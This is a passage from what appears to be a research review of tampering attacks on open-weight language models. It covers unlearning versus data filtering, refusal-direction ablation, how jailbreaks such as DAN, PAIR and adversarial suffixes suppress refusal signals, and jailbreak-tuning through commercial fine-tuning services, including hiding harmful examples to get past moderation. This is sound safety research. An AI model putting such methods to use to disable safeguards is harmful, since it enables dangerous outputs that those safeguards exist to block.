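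A model that resists fine-tuning can still comply with plain harmful requests. With no attack, the TAR version of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 29% of HarmBench requests, while the undefended version complied with 7%. A developer who tested only fine-tuning would have missed this and most of the model's weakness to ablation.

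## Models that lack the dangerous knowledge

Nearly every defence described so far tries to stop a model from using dangerous material it has already learned. A developer can instead keep the material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Prompts may not distinguish the two kinds of model, but someone who can change the weights has to teach the material to a model that never learned it, rather than just uncover it.

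### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test to tell hidden knowledge from removed knowledge. Their definition of removal is strict. Take a question such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. An unlearning method has removed the answer only if the resulting weights carry no information about which year is correct:

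I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the correct answer, θ the original weights, U the unlearning method and I the mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another.

Deeb and Roger approximate this with an attack. They collect facts that nobody could infer from one another and split them at random into two sets, T and V. After unlearning both sets, they retrain the model on T and test it on V. Since T does not teach V, a large improvement on V must come from knowledge that was still in the weights. They compare the result with the original model after the same retraining:

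recovery rate = accuracy of unlearned model on V / accuracy of original model on V

The experiments tested the unlearning methods gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

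To check that retraining on one set of facts (T) does not teach the held-out facts (V), Deeb and Roger invented names with random birth years and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The only case of apparent removal also involved these birthdays. When Deeb and Roger taught them to a model by fine-tuning and then tried to unlearn them, two of the three unlearning methods brought the recovery rate below 35%. Facts that a model has only just learned may be easier to remove, so tests that use them can make an unlearning method look better than it is.

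### A relearning curve for two invented models

Suppose model A learned hazardous biology and then went through unlearning, while model B's training data never included the subject. Both score 26% on plain questions and 28% with the best prompt testers can find. The testers then fine-tune both models on the same facts and plot each model's accuracy against the amount of training. This plot is called a relearning curve.

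| Steps | A on T | B on T | A on V | B on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 20 | 58% | 31% | 55% | 27% |
| 100 | 79% | 48% | 64% | 28% |
| 500 | 97% | 95% | 66% | 30% |

By step 500 both models know the facts in T, so their final scores on T look alike, but their scores on V are far apart. If the original version of model A scores 70% on V after the same training, the recovery rate is 94% (66/70) for A and 43% (30/70) for B. B's rate looks high only because guessing alone would give 36% (25/70). Subtracting the 25 points due to guessing from every score gives recovery rates of 91% for A and 11% for B.

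The curves on T also differ early on, when A gains 32 points in 20 steps and B gains 5. A tester without a set of independent facts would have to rely on this difference in speed. Deeb and Roger object that relearning time has no reliable baseline, since nobody knows in advance how many steps a model would need to learn the material for the first time. A comparison model that never saw the material would provide a baseline, but few developers will have trained such a model.

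A gradual curve is also ambiguous. The model may lack the fact, or a defence such as TAR or RepNoise may be slowing fine-tuning without having removed it. Deeb and Roger recovered the knowledge from a RepNoise model by searching more widely for good fine-tuning settings. A steep curve is strong evidence of hidden knowledge. Even the test on V could miss knowledge if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network.

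### Filtering hazardous biology out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) built real counterparts of models A and B by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178. A small classifier can then review the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones.

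The strong filter dropped every flagged document without review, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% from a final phase on higher-quality text. The weak filter used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of documents there. Running both stages throughout would add less than 1% to training compute.

| Training data | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options not shown | General tests |
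|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

In the third column, the software scores each possible answer by the probability the model assigns to it, without showing the model the alternatives. This matters because the options in a multiple-choice question can reveal the correct answer. For example, always picking the longest option scores 46% on the full WMDP-Bio test. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the filtered models beat guessing only when they could see the options.

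Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format does not explain the low scores. Further training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, filtered in the same way, raised the scores of both the weakly filtered model and the unfiltered model by only 2 points.

For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breakers targeting hazardous biology to the unfiltered model, with and without latent adversarial training. Neither filtering nor circuit breakers was clearly better in the prompt-level tests. Circuit breakers did slightly better on multiple-choice questions and against prompts with 16 worked examples, while filtering did slightly better when the options were hidden and, on average, against a version of GCG.

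O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with post-training defences. When they fine-tuned the models on text unrelated to biology, the circuit breakers soon stopped working, so the model with circuit breakers must have kept the hazardous knowledge. The filtered models' scores did not change. A developer could run this second test without handling any hazardous data.

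Latent perturbations raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount, but failed when the options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack exploited a general shortcut for choosing among options. If so, a tester who used only multiple-choice questions could wrongly conclude that a filtered model still contained the dangerous knowledge.

The longest run that O'Brien and colleagues found in comparable earlier work was 3,000 steps, although earlier teams often had no reason to continue once a defence had failed. An attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run 10,000. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to obtain, and point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. When they fine-tuned on 80,000 of the documents their own filter had removed, the attack worked less well than with the scientific papers.

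### Putting the missing information in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use information they had never learned. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without its abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model largely stopped it from using the abstract, but fine-tuning the model and then supplying the abstract defeated every defence they tried.

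Here too, prompt attacks can elicit more than fine-tuning does. A filtered model may resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning yet answer correctly when given a single document in its context. Prompt tests and fine-tuning tests will both miss this if they don't supply documents. The danger depends on how easily an attacker can find the right documents and how much of the task consists of looking things up.

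### Distillation and later work on filtering

Filtering requires a developer to decide what to remove before pretraining. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) proposes a method for a model that has already been trained. It first applies unlearning, then trains a new model with random initial weights to reproduce the unlearned model's output probabilities. The new model learns only from the old model's outputs, so it is unlikely to acquire knowledge that the old model holds but does not express. Models distilled this way relearned the forgotten material much more slowly than models with unlearning alone. The improvement was smaller, though still marked, when RMU was used to unlearn arithmetic. According to O'Brien and colleagues, these experiments used models of at most 500 million parameters and at most 500 steps of fine-tuning.

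Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents from the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Document filtering was less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, so a developer can combine filtering with refusal training.

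In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary steps of pretraining, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. They then attacked each model by training it on medical text, and counted how many tokens it needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The results below are for models with about 1 billion parameters. The middle column shows how much worse each model was at medical questions before the attack, measured as extra loss on the correct answers.

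| Method | Extra loss before attack | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

Before the attack, the RMU model showed the least knowledge of the four models, yet the attack took only about a fourteenth as many tokens as it did on the suppressed model. The RMU model's loss fell steeply at the start of fine-tuning, while the suppressed model's fell gradually. A tester who ranked the models by their initial scores would have wrongly picked the RMU model as the most resistant.

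The first row is hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. The studies' different measures probably explain much of the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by learning its vocabulary and style, but answering a question about a particular virus requires a particular fact. The studies also used different subjects, filters and model sizes. Claims about how much fine-tuning a filtered model can withstand therefore apply only to the measure used. Even 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the suppressed model's pretraining data.

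### When a low prompt score carries over

A low score on a knowledge test predicts how a model will behave under tampering only if the developer knows why the score is low. Three pieces of evidence would together make a reasonable case that the knowledge is missing: records of what the filter removed, a score that stays low after benign fine-tuning, and accuracy on independent facts that stays flat while the model is retrained on others. If the developer relied on unlearning, the default assumption should be that the knowledge is still there, given how much fine-tuning recovered in the 65-model study by Che and colleagues.

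This reasoning applies to knowledge, and much less to a disposition to comply. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from another team, one of them trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the filtered model scored 0.00 for harmful compliance with plain requests, and the other scored 0.16. After full fine-tuning, the scores were 0.56 for the filtered model and 0.55 for the other. With worked examples of compliance in the prompt, they were 0.85 and 0.67. Agreeing to a request takes no specialised facts, so an attacker has little to restore after filtering. Similarly, ablation easily undid the refusals of the safety-pretrained SafeLM.

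Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering and poorly on niche topics. They say it is an open question whether filtering can work for skills with both harmful and legitimate uses, such as hacking, where the same material teaches attack and defence. They also note that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard.

There is little evidence from the largest models. OpenAI's researchers found one implementation of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Several other frontier developers mention filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that described precisely what it had removed or how it had checked the result. Extrapolating from small models is risky because the two available trends differ. Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduced medical ability more in larger models. Glarou and Jaggi found that the number of tokens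 needed to undo document filtering fell slightly, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million, as models grew from 113 million to about 1 billion parameters.

Developers of biological models already rely on data filtering. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and the data for the protein model ESM3-open leaves out many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes filtering's resistance to tampering as untested in biological models. It sets out to measure this resistance by training protein models of several sizes on filtered data, then fine-tuning them to recover the lost ability.

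## Whether the attacks disable the same internal mechanism

Most open-weight models withhold harmful answers by refusing rather than because they lack the knowledge, and prompts, ablation and fine-tuning can all undo refusal. If these attacks disable the same mechanism inside a model, the result of one should help predict the results of the others; otherwise, a tester has to run each of them. Che and colleagues could summarise the scores of eleven attacks with three principal components, but attack scores alone do not identify what each attack changes inside the model. To investigate this, other researchers have recorded activations during successful attacks or compared models altered by different attacks.

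### What jailbreak prompts do to the refusal direction

The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from experiments on the refusal direction, which is the direction that ablation removes. Arditi and colleagues found that adding this direction to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests. They then tested whether a jailbreak prompt changes activations along the same direction. On Qwen 1.8B Chat, they ran 128 harmful requests unchanged, with an adversarial suffix (an optimised string that defeats refusal), and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the activation at the last token and the refusal direction. The similarity was high for the unchanged requests and those with the random suffix, but with the adversarial suffix it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

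Part of the cause lay in the attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful instruction. With the adversarial suffix, they drew on the suffix instead, and their contribution dropped sharply. The suffix therefore suppressed the same direction that ablation deletes. Arditi and colleagues note that they studied only one suffix on one model, and that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

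Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, report a comparable drop in similarity for jailbreak prompts. They infer that ablation can stand in for the worst effect of a jailbreak, and base a defence called DeepRefusal on that idea. During training, DeepRefusal removes the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and token positions, and the model learns to refuse anyway. They report that the method cut attack success by about 95% across four model families and six attacks, some of which the training had not simulated.

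If training against ablation also protects against prompt attacks, the two attacks probably have something in common, and ReFAT's results also suggest this. DeepRefusal is weaker evidence than it looks because its training also included harmful answer openings, which may explain some of the protection. Xie and colleagues leave fine-tuning attacks out of scope, so their results support some inference between prompts and ablation but none from prompts to fine-tuning.

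### Refusal in the first few tokens

A second argument for a shared weakness is that safety training mostly changes the start of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compares safety-trained models with their base versions and connects this shallowness to several kinds of attack. In Xie and colleagues' summary, the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions, which measures how much they differ, is largest at the early tokens of an answer, and safety training leaves later tokens insufficiently aligned.

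Shallow training would also explain why attacks other than prefilling succeed. A jailbreak prompt can make a compliant opening more likely, and fine-tuning can teach the model to produce one, so the answer gets past the point where the model usually refuses. Xie and colleagues tested part of this account by prefilling the answers to 100 harmful requests with harmful text of varying length. Longer prefills succeeded much more often.

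Safety training that affects later tokens in an answer appears to help against prefilling. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly a model suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers at each position. At positions 20 to 100, average suppression was 9.0 with the paper's training method, compared with 3.3 with standard preference training. Models trained with the paper's method also resisted prefilling better.

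The link to fine-tuning is less useful to a developer who releases open weights. The 2024 paper proposes a fine-tuning loss that limits changes to the model's predictions at early positions, which makes safety training harder to undo. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could impose this loss, but someone who has downloaded the weights can train without it. Shallow refusal in a prompt or prefill test therefore suggests that a model is vulnerable to fine-tuning, though a model with deeper refusal may be vulnerable too.

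### Stronger jailbreaks and stronger fine-tuning attacks

Jailbreak-tuning, one of the fine-tuning attacks in TamperBench, links prompt attacks and weight attacks most directly, because the attacker uses the same jailbreak in the training examples and in the prompts to the tuned model. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) applied this attack to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through commercial fine-tuning services. It compared each jailbreak's StrongREJECT score as a prompt on the original model with its score in the full attack. Jailbreaks that worked better as prompts tended to make stronger fine-tuning attacks. The trend remained when the analysis excluded jailbreaks that had scored zero as prompts.

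Murphy and colleagues suggest that attacks, and perhaps defences, could transfer between prompts and fine-tuning, but they caution that they had few data points, especially for jailbreaks that were effective as prompts. Some correlation is expected because the jailbreak is present when the tuned model answers, so any effect it has as a prompt can contribute to both scores. This cannot fully explain the correlation, because tuning a model on plain harmful examples and adding the jailbreak only afterwards produced only part of the effect.

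The correlation is across attacks, not across models. Suppose two jailbreaks score 0.1 and 0.3 as prompts on model A and 0.4 and 0.6 on model B, but 0.7 and 0.9 on both models after jailbreak-tuning. The stronger prompt makes the stronger fine-tuning attack on each model, but model A, which resists the prompts much better, is no more resistant to tuning than model B. Murphy and colleagues observed something similar in their own data, where scores often differed less between models after jailbreak-tuning than after plain harmful fine-tuning.

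Some instructions that are not jailbreaks on their own can also strengthen a fine-tuning attack. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after plain harmful fine-tuning, and 0.7 or more when the training examples included an innocent instruction about writing style. The effect was inconsistent on Llama and Qwen models.

The choice of jailbreak may matter less to someone who has the weights and so doesn't have to get past a service's moderation. Murphy and colleagues had to hide a small share of harmful examples among benign ones to do so on some services. When they varied the strength of training on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, all the attacks did similarly little damage with weak training and similarly great damage with strong training. The choice of jailbreak made a difference only at intermediate strengths. A tester can reasonably use prompt results to decide which jailbreaks to include in a fine-tuning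 test, but not to decide whether the model needs that test.

### Several directions that control refusal

The simplest version of the shared-mechanism account assumes a single refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient-based optimisation to look for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They describe each region as a cone, the set of all vectors

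r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0,

where the vectors b₁ to bₖ are at right angles to one another. To test a cone, they sampled 256 vectors from it and measured how often a model complied with harmful requests after the ablation of each vector. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

Two directions at right angles may not be separate mechanisms, because removing one in an early layer can change the activation along the other in a later layer. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, notes that Wollschläger and colleagues had to account for both linear and nonlinear effects to identify directions that do not affect each other in this way.

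Removing any one of the directions sampled from the cone could suppress refusal, so the directions don't act as backups for one another, and a cone doesn't make a model safer against ablation. It gives the attacker more options. A jailbreak prompt may lower the activation along one direction while barely affecting another, so a measurement along a single direction could miss the prompt's effect. The search also finds directions that can control refusal, but existing jailbreaks may use only some of them.

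*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares eleven kinds of refusal. The directions for safety and content policy resembled each other more than they resembled those for requests beyond a model's abilities, but steering along any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of internal features common to all the kinds, plus others that mainly affect the style of a refusal. Ablation left some refusal components in place. On this evidence, single-direction ablation would be a fair test of the common core but could understate what a more thorough attacker can remove.

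### Jailbreaks that suppress different signals

Recognising a request as harmful and refusing it may be separate steps. *Minionese* summarises experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusals while the harmfulness signal remained.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded both signals during three kinds of successful jailbreak. DAN prompts the model to adopt a persona, PAIR rewrites the request, and CodeAttack disguises it as code. The table shows the pattern in layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B.

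| Input | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active | Strong |
| DAN | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

PAIR is the hardest jailbreak to explain with a single mechanism. Its prompts succeeded while the refusal direction was active, so the explanation that Arditi and colleagues found for one adversarial suffix cannot account for every jailbreak. This result also conflicts with a statement in the paper's introduction that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. The pattern also depends on the layer measured. Chua and colleagues chose a layer where harmfulness and refusal were nearly at right angles. Around layer 12 they lay close to a single axis, so a measurement there might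 make the three jailbreaks look more alike.

The harmfulness signal reappeared while the model was writing, even when the prompt had suppressed it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a related effect, in which a model's activations for harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart as the answers grew longer. The signal was clearest when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

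Chua and colleagues used these findings to train models in which harmfulness and refusal activate together. The training penalises a harmful prompt by

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where p_harm and p_ref are the cosine similarities to the two directions and m is the level that both should reach. A similar term applies to the first 32 tokens of the answer. The average attack success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B. The tests covered only attackers who use prompts, so the improvement should not count as evidence about edited weights.

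Even a jailbreak that suppresses refusal may do so less completely than ablation. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) examined individual attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. In each model, about 20 heads, mostly in early layers, contributed less to refusal under successful jailbreaks. A similar number, mostly in middle layers, contributed more under attack than for plain harmful requests.

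To test whether the early heads matter, Yin and colleagues suppressed them on requests that the models had refused. Suppressing eight heads raised attack success from about zero to 95.0% on Llama-3 and 81.6% on Llama-2, while suppressing about 20 random heads gave only 4.0% and 10.2%. They claim only that suppressing these heads is enough to cause compliance, and they allow that real jailbreaks may also use other routes. Their sample was also small and unusual, since of roughly 10,000 attack attempts, only 176 on Llama-3 and 378 on Llama-2 turned a refusal into compliance.

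Under attack, the middle-layer signal averaged 72% of its strength for plain harmful requests on Llama-3 and 56% on Llama-2. The remaining activity could still be used to identify harmful requests. On a Qwen 7B model, a detector based on internal activations had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.860, compared with 0.506 when the researchers used the model's own refusals as the detector.

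Ablation removes the refusal direction at every layer and position, including the middle layers, where much of the signal survives a jailbreak. It could therefore succeed on a model whose early heads are hard to suppress with a prompt. How well a prompt test predicts the success of ablation probably depends on which jailbreaks it uses. DAN is a closer analogue of ablation than PAIR because it suppresses refusal while leaving the harmfulness signal active, but nobody appears to have tested whether DAN results are a better predictor than PAIR results.

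### Two fine-tuning attacks that damage different stages

Fine-tuning attacks can also differ internally. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng et al., 2024) compares two of them on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The explicit harmful attack trains the model on examples of compliance with harmful requests, while the identity-shifting attack trains it to take on a new identity and begin its answers by introducing itself. Each attack raised the average harmfulness of the model's answers from nearly 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale.

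Leong and colleagues divided refusal into three stages: recognising the request as harmful, starting to refuse, and completing the refusal. To test recognition, they computed a probe at each layer of the original model, in the same way as a refusal direction, and applied the probes to the attacked models. In the original model, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests well from about layer 14 onward. They worked almost as well after the identity-shifting attack, but after the explicit attack their accuracy fell sharply beyond layer 19. The harmfulness signal therefore still formed in the middle of the network but did not reach the upper layers intact.

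The attacks also differed in how they changed the first word of an answer. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. The explicit attack lowered the logits of typical refusal openings, such as "Sorry", by an average of 7.0, and the identity-shifting attack lowered them by 3.9. Relative to a token whose logit did not change, a drop of 7.0 divides a token's probability by e⁷, or about 1,100, and a drop of 3.9 by about 49. Both attacks raised the logits of compliant openings by about 4.

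To examine the completion stage, the researchers started the fine-tuned models' answers with the opening words of a refusal. With 50 such tokens, the models still gave unsafe answers about half as often as they did without them, so fine-tuning had changed more than the first few tokens. The identity-shifting attack generally did more damage at this stage. Prefilling attacks test the reverse case, in which a model has to refuse after a harmful opening.

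The study covers only one model and two attacks, so it cannot establish how common such differences are. It does show that fine-tuning attacks do not all work through the same mechanism, which makes the disagreement between the fine-tuning attacks in the 65-model study less surprising. A safeguard's resistance to one kind of harmful training data is limited evidence that it will resist another.

### Similar compliance in three altered models

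In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) make the broadest comparison of tampering attacks, using three methods to alter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to imitate harmful answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded them for writing answers that a judge model rated as more harmful. The third method was refusal ablation. On two sets of plain harmful requests, all three methods brought the models close to the maximum harmfulness score of 5.

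The altered models differed considerably in other respects. The table shows, as percentages, their accuracy on tests of instruction-following (IFEval), coding (HumanEval) and mathematics (GSM8K), and their results on a separate pool of harmful requests. An answer counts as valid if the model complied and a further check confirmed the content.

| Model | Instructions | Coding | Mathematics | Complied | Valid harmful answer |
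|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 69 | 85 | 84 | 24 | 20 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 67 | 84 | 84 | 74 | 56 |
| Qwen, ablation | 70 | 85 | 85 | 69 | 54 |
| Qwen, supervised | 25 | 71 | 75 | 67 | 54 |
| Llama, original | 60 | 68 | 77 | 23 | 22 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 61 | 69 | 78 | 81 | 66 |
| Llama, ablation | 61 | 67 | 77 | 78 | 60 |
| Llama, supervised | 24 | 0 | 2 | 46 | 31 |

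The supervised Llama model had lost nearly all its coding and mathematical ability, and it complied much less often than the other two altered Llama models on this pool of requests. So the comparison of equally harmful models holds fairly well for Qwen but not for Llama. The TamperBench results under a utility constraint show that supervised fine-tuning need not do this much damage. Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that they had to train the supervised models further to match the others' compliance, and that their training settings may have caused some of the loss.

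Reinforcement learning had side effects that these tests do not measure. Llama's accuracy on a truthfulness test fell from 55% to 45%. The models also claimed to have done things they could not do, and gave information about things that do not exist. When asked about invented entities, the original Llama model treated them as real 16% of the time, the ablated model 12.5%, and the reinforcement-learned model 97%. A little more training that rewarded the reinforcement-learned model for admitting its limits reduced this rate to 2%, but lowered its compliance with harmful requests only from 81% to 76%. An evaluator who counts every willing answer as harmful would overestimate the harmfulness of a model that agrees to requests it cannot fulfil.

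Kabir and Tiganj also asked each altered model to rate whether a harmful request broke safety policy, whether an assistant should refuse it, and whether it sought usable harmful guidance. Models altered by reinforcement learning gave much the same ratings as the originals, even for requests they would carry out. The ratings collapsed in models altered by supervised fine-tuning. Ablation had an intermediate effect on Qwen and almost none on Llama. A model's compliance therefore doesn't show whether it can still identify a request as harmful.

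The researchers then added an instruction to reflect on safety before answering. The table shows the average harmfulness of the answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen, supervised | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 5.00 | 2.70 |
| Llama, supervised | 4.9 | 2.5 |

The contrast is large on Qwen but absent on Llama, where the supervised model's score fell slightly more than the reinforcement-learned model's. Kabir and Tiganj describe supervised models as barely sensitive to reflection, which their Llama figures contradict. The supervised Llama model was badly damaged, so its lower score might reflect poor answers as much as restored caution. The ablated models also became less harmful, moderately on Qwen and more clearly on Llama. The instruction doesn't protect against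 someone who runs the model privately, because they can leave it out.

A repair experiment gave more consistent results across the two families. Restoring the original model's refusal direction brought back much of the refusal in the ablated models, some of it in the models trained with reinforcement learning, and essentially none in those trained with supervised learning. Ablation was, as expected, the easiest to reverse, because the repair put back what the attack had removed. The models trained with reinforcement learning had kept much more of the original refusal signal than the supervised models, and their activations stayed closer to the original model's overall.

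Kabir and Tiganj did not repeat the training with different random seeds, and they warn that their measures of similarity and repair cannot prove that a safety mechanism is intact or destroyed. They also used no jailbreak prompts, so they compare forms of tampering only with one another. Their results still give testers good reason not to assume that a defence or detector that works after one form of tampering will work after another.

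### How far a shared direction would help a tester

Even if every attack acted through one refusal direction, prompt results could predict tampering results poorly. Let s be the strength of a model's activation along the refusal direction when it reads a harmful request. Suppose two models each refuse only when s is above 3, and that s is 10 for model A and 5 for model B. A jailbreak that lowers s by 4 leaves model A at 6, so it refuses, and model B at 1, so it complies. A jailbreak that lowers s by 3 has the same outcome. Model B is weaker under both prompt attacks, and a tester who had run one could have predicted the result of the other.

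Ablation sets s to 0 in both models, so both comply. Model A's wide margin protected it from prompts but does not help when an attack removes the signal altogether. To resist ablation, a model needs a way of refusing that does not depend on s. This may be why, in Yu and colleagues' tests, LAT and ReFAT performed almost equally well against prompts but very differently under ablation. ReFAT's training, like ART's, includes ablation.

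Fine-tuning can leave s unchanged but alter how later layers respond to it, which in this simple model means raising τ. The reinforcement-learned models that Kabir and Tiganj studied look roughly like this, since they complied despite keeping much of the refusal signal. Jailbreak prompts test the gap between s and τ in the published weights but do not measure how much training it takes to change τ.

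## How stable prompt results are across training runs and settings

A jailbreak test can give a different result when someone repeats it. Language models choose their words partly at random, automated judges make mistakes, and details such as the system prompt can change the outcome. This instability limits how well a prompt score can predict the result of any other attack, even one that exploits the same internal mechanism. The psychologist Charles Spearman published the relevant formula in 1904:

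observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

A score's reliability is the share of its variation that comes from real differences rather than measurement error. It is also the expected correlation between two repeats of the same test. If two scores each have a reliability of 0.8, we should expect an observed correlation of at most 0.8, even if the two attacks exploit exactly the same weakness. This limit assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated.

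### Which prompts break a model

Most jailbreak studies test one finished model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model's jailbreaks would still work if the developer trained it again. They used DataDecide, a public collection of language models that includes 75 with 1 billion parameters. These cover 25 data recipes (ways of choosing and filtering the pretraining text), with three pretraining runs each. The runs for a recipe differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data.

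Chang and colleagues gave each of the 75 models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model did not refuse. For each pair of models, they correlated these rates across the prompts, using Spearman's formula to correct for the small number of answers.

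| What differs between the two models | Correlation across prompts | Prompts that reliably break one model and also the other | Leads of 10 to 20 points between two attack templates that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the safety-training examples | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Pretraining run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Most of the drop comes from the new pretraining run, and changing the data as well adds little. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. In the third column, a prompt counts as reliable if it avoids a refusal at least nine times in ten. Some of the 25% that fail to carry over in the first row are therefore near that threshold.

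An attack template is a fixed text into which an attacker can insert any harmful request. Chang and colleagues compared 91 templates across pairs of models. The same template worked best on both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in the order of the safety training, but in 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs of the same recipe. Each template's score is based on 5 to 24 prompts, so noise probably explains some of the changes in which template worked best.

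The correlation of 0.811 may overstate how much two pretraining runs have in common. All the models tend to refuse the plainest harmful requests and comply under the strongest templates, which makes any two of them look similar. On one set of 1,212 prompts, the researchers subtracted the average effect of each template and each request for every model. The remaining variation correlated at 0.946 between models from one pretraining run, but at only 0.421 between models from different runs of the same recipe.

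Fixing the random seed does not prevent this variation. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more with its original seed, and the three models' results had an average pairwise correlation of only 0.844. GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order, and the resulting rounding differences grow over a long training run.

The high correlation in the first row also depends on using identical safety data. When the researchers replaced that data with the same amount from other public sources, models from the same pretraining run correlated at only 0.558 with their earlier versions. Nearly all of the drop came from prompts in the WildJailbreak collection, where the correlation was 0.390. The original safety data included training examples from WildJailbreak, which the replacement data lacked. On the other main group of jailbreak prompts, the correlation was still 0.821.

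Despite this instability, a prompt test can still describe the tested model well. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets that exact checkpoint, and a new pretraining run would produce a different model. The instability matters when a developer relies on results from an earlier version or another company's model. It also limits what we can infer from the 65-model study by Che and colleagues. All 65 models descend from a single pretraining run, so we cannot tell how much of the study's pattern of correlations is particular to that run.

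### How often a model breaks

Different prompts can break two models and still produce the same overall attack success rate, so Chang and colleagues analysed each model's average rate separately. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in these averages, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety training for 19%. The recipe therefore appears to matter much more for how often a model breaks than for which prompts break it. This is tentative because the 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%. With a different automated judge, the recipe's share was 23% and the pretraining run's was 49%.

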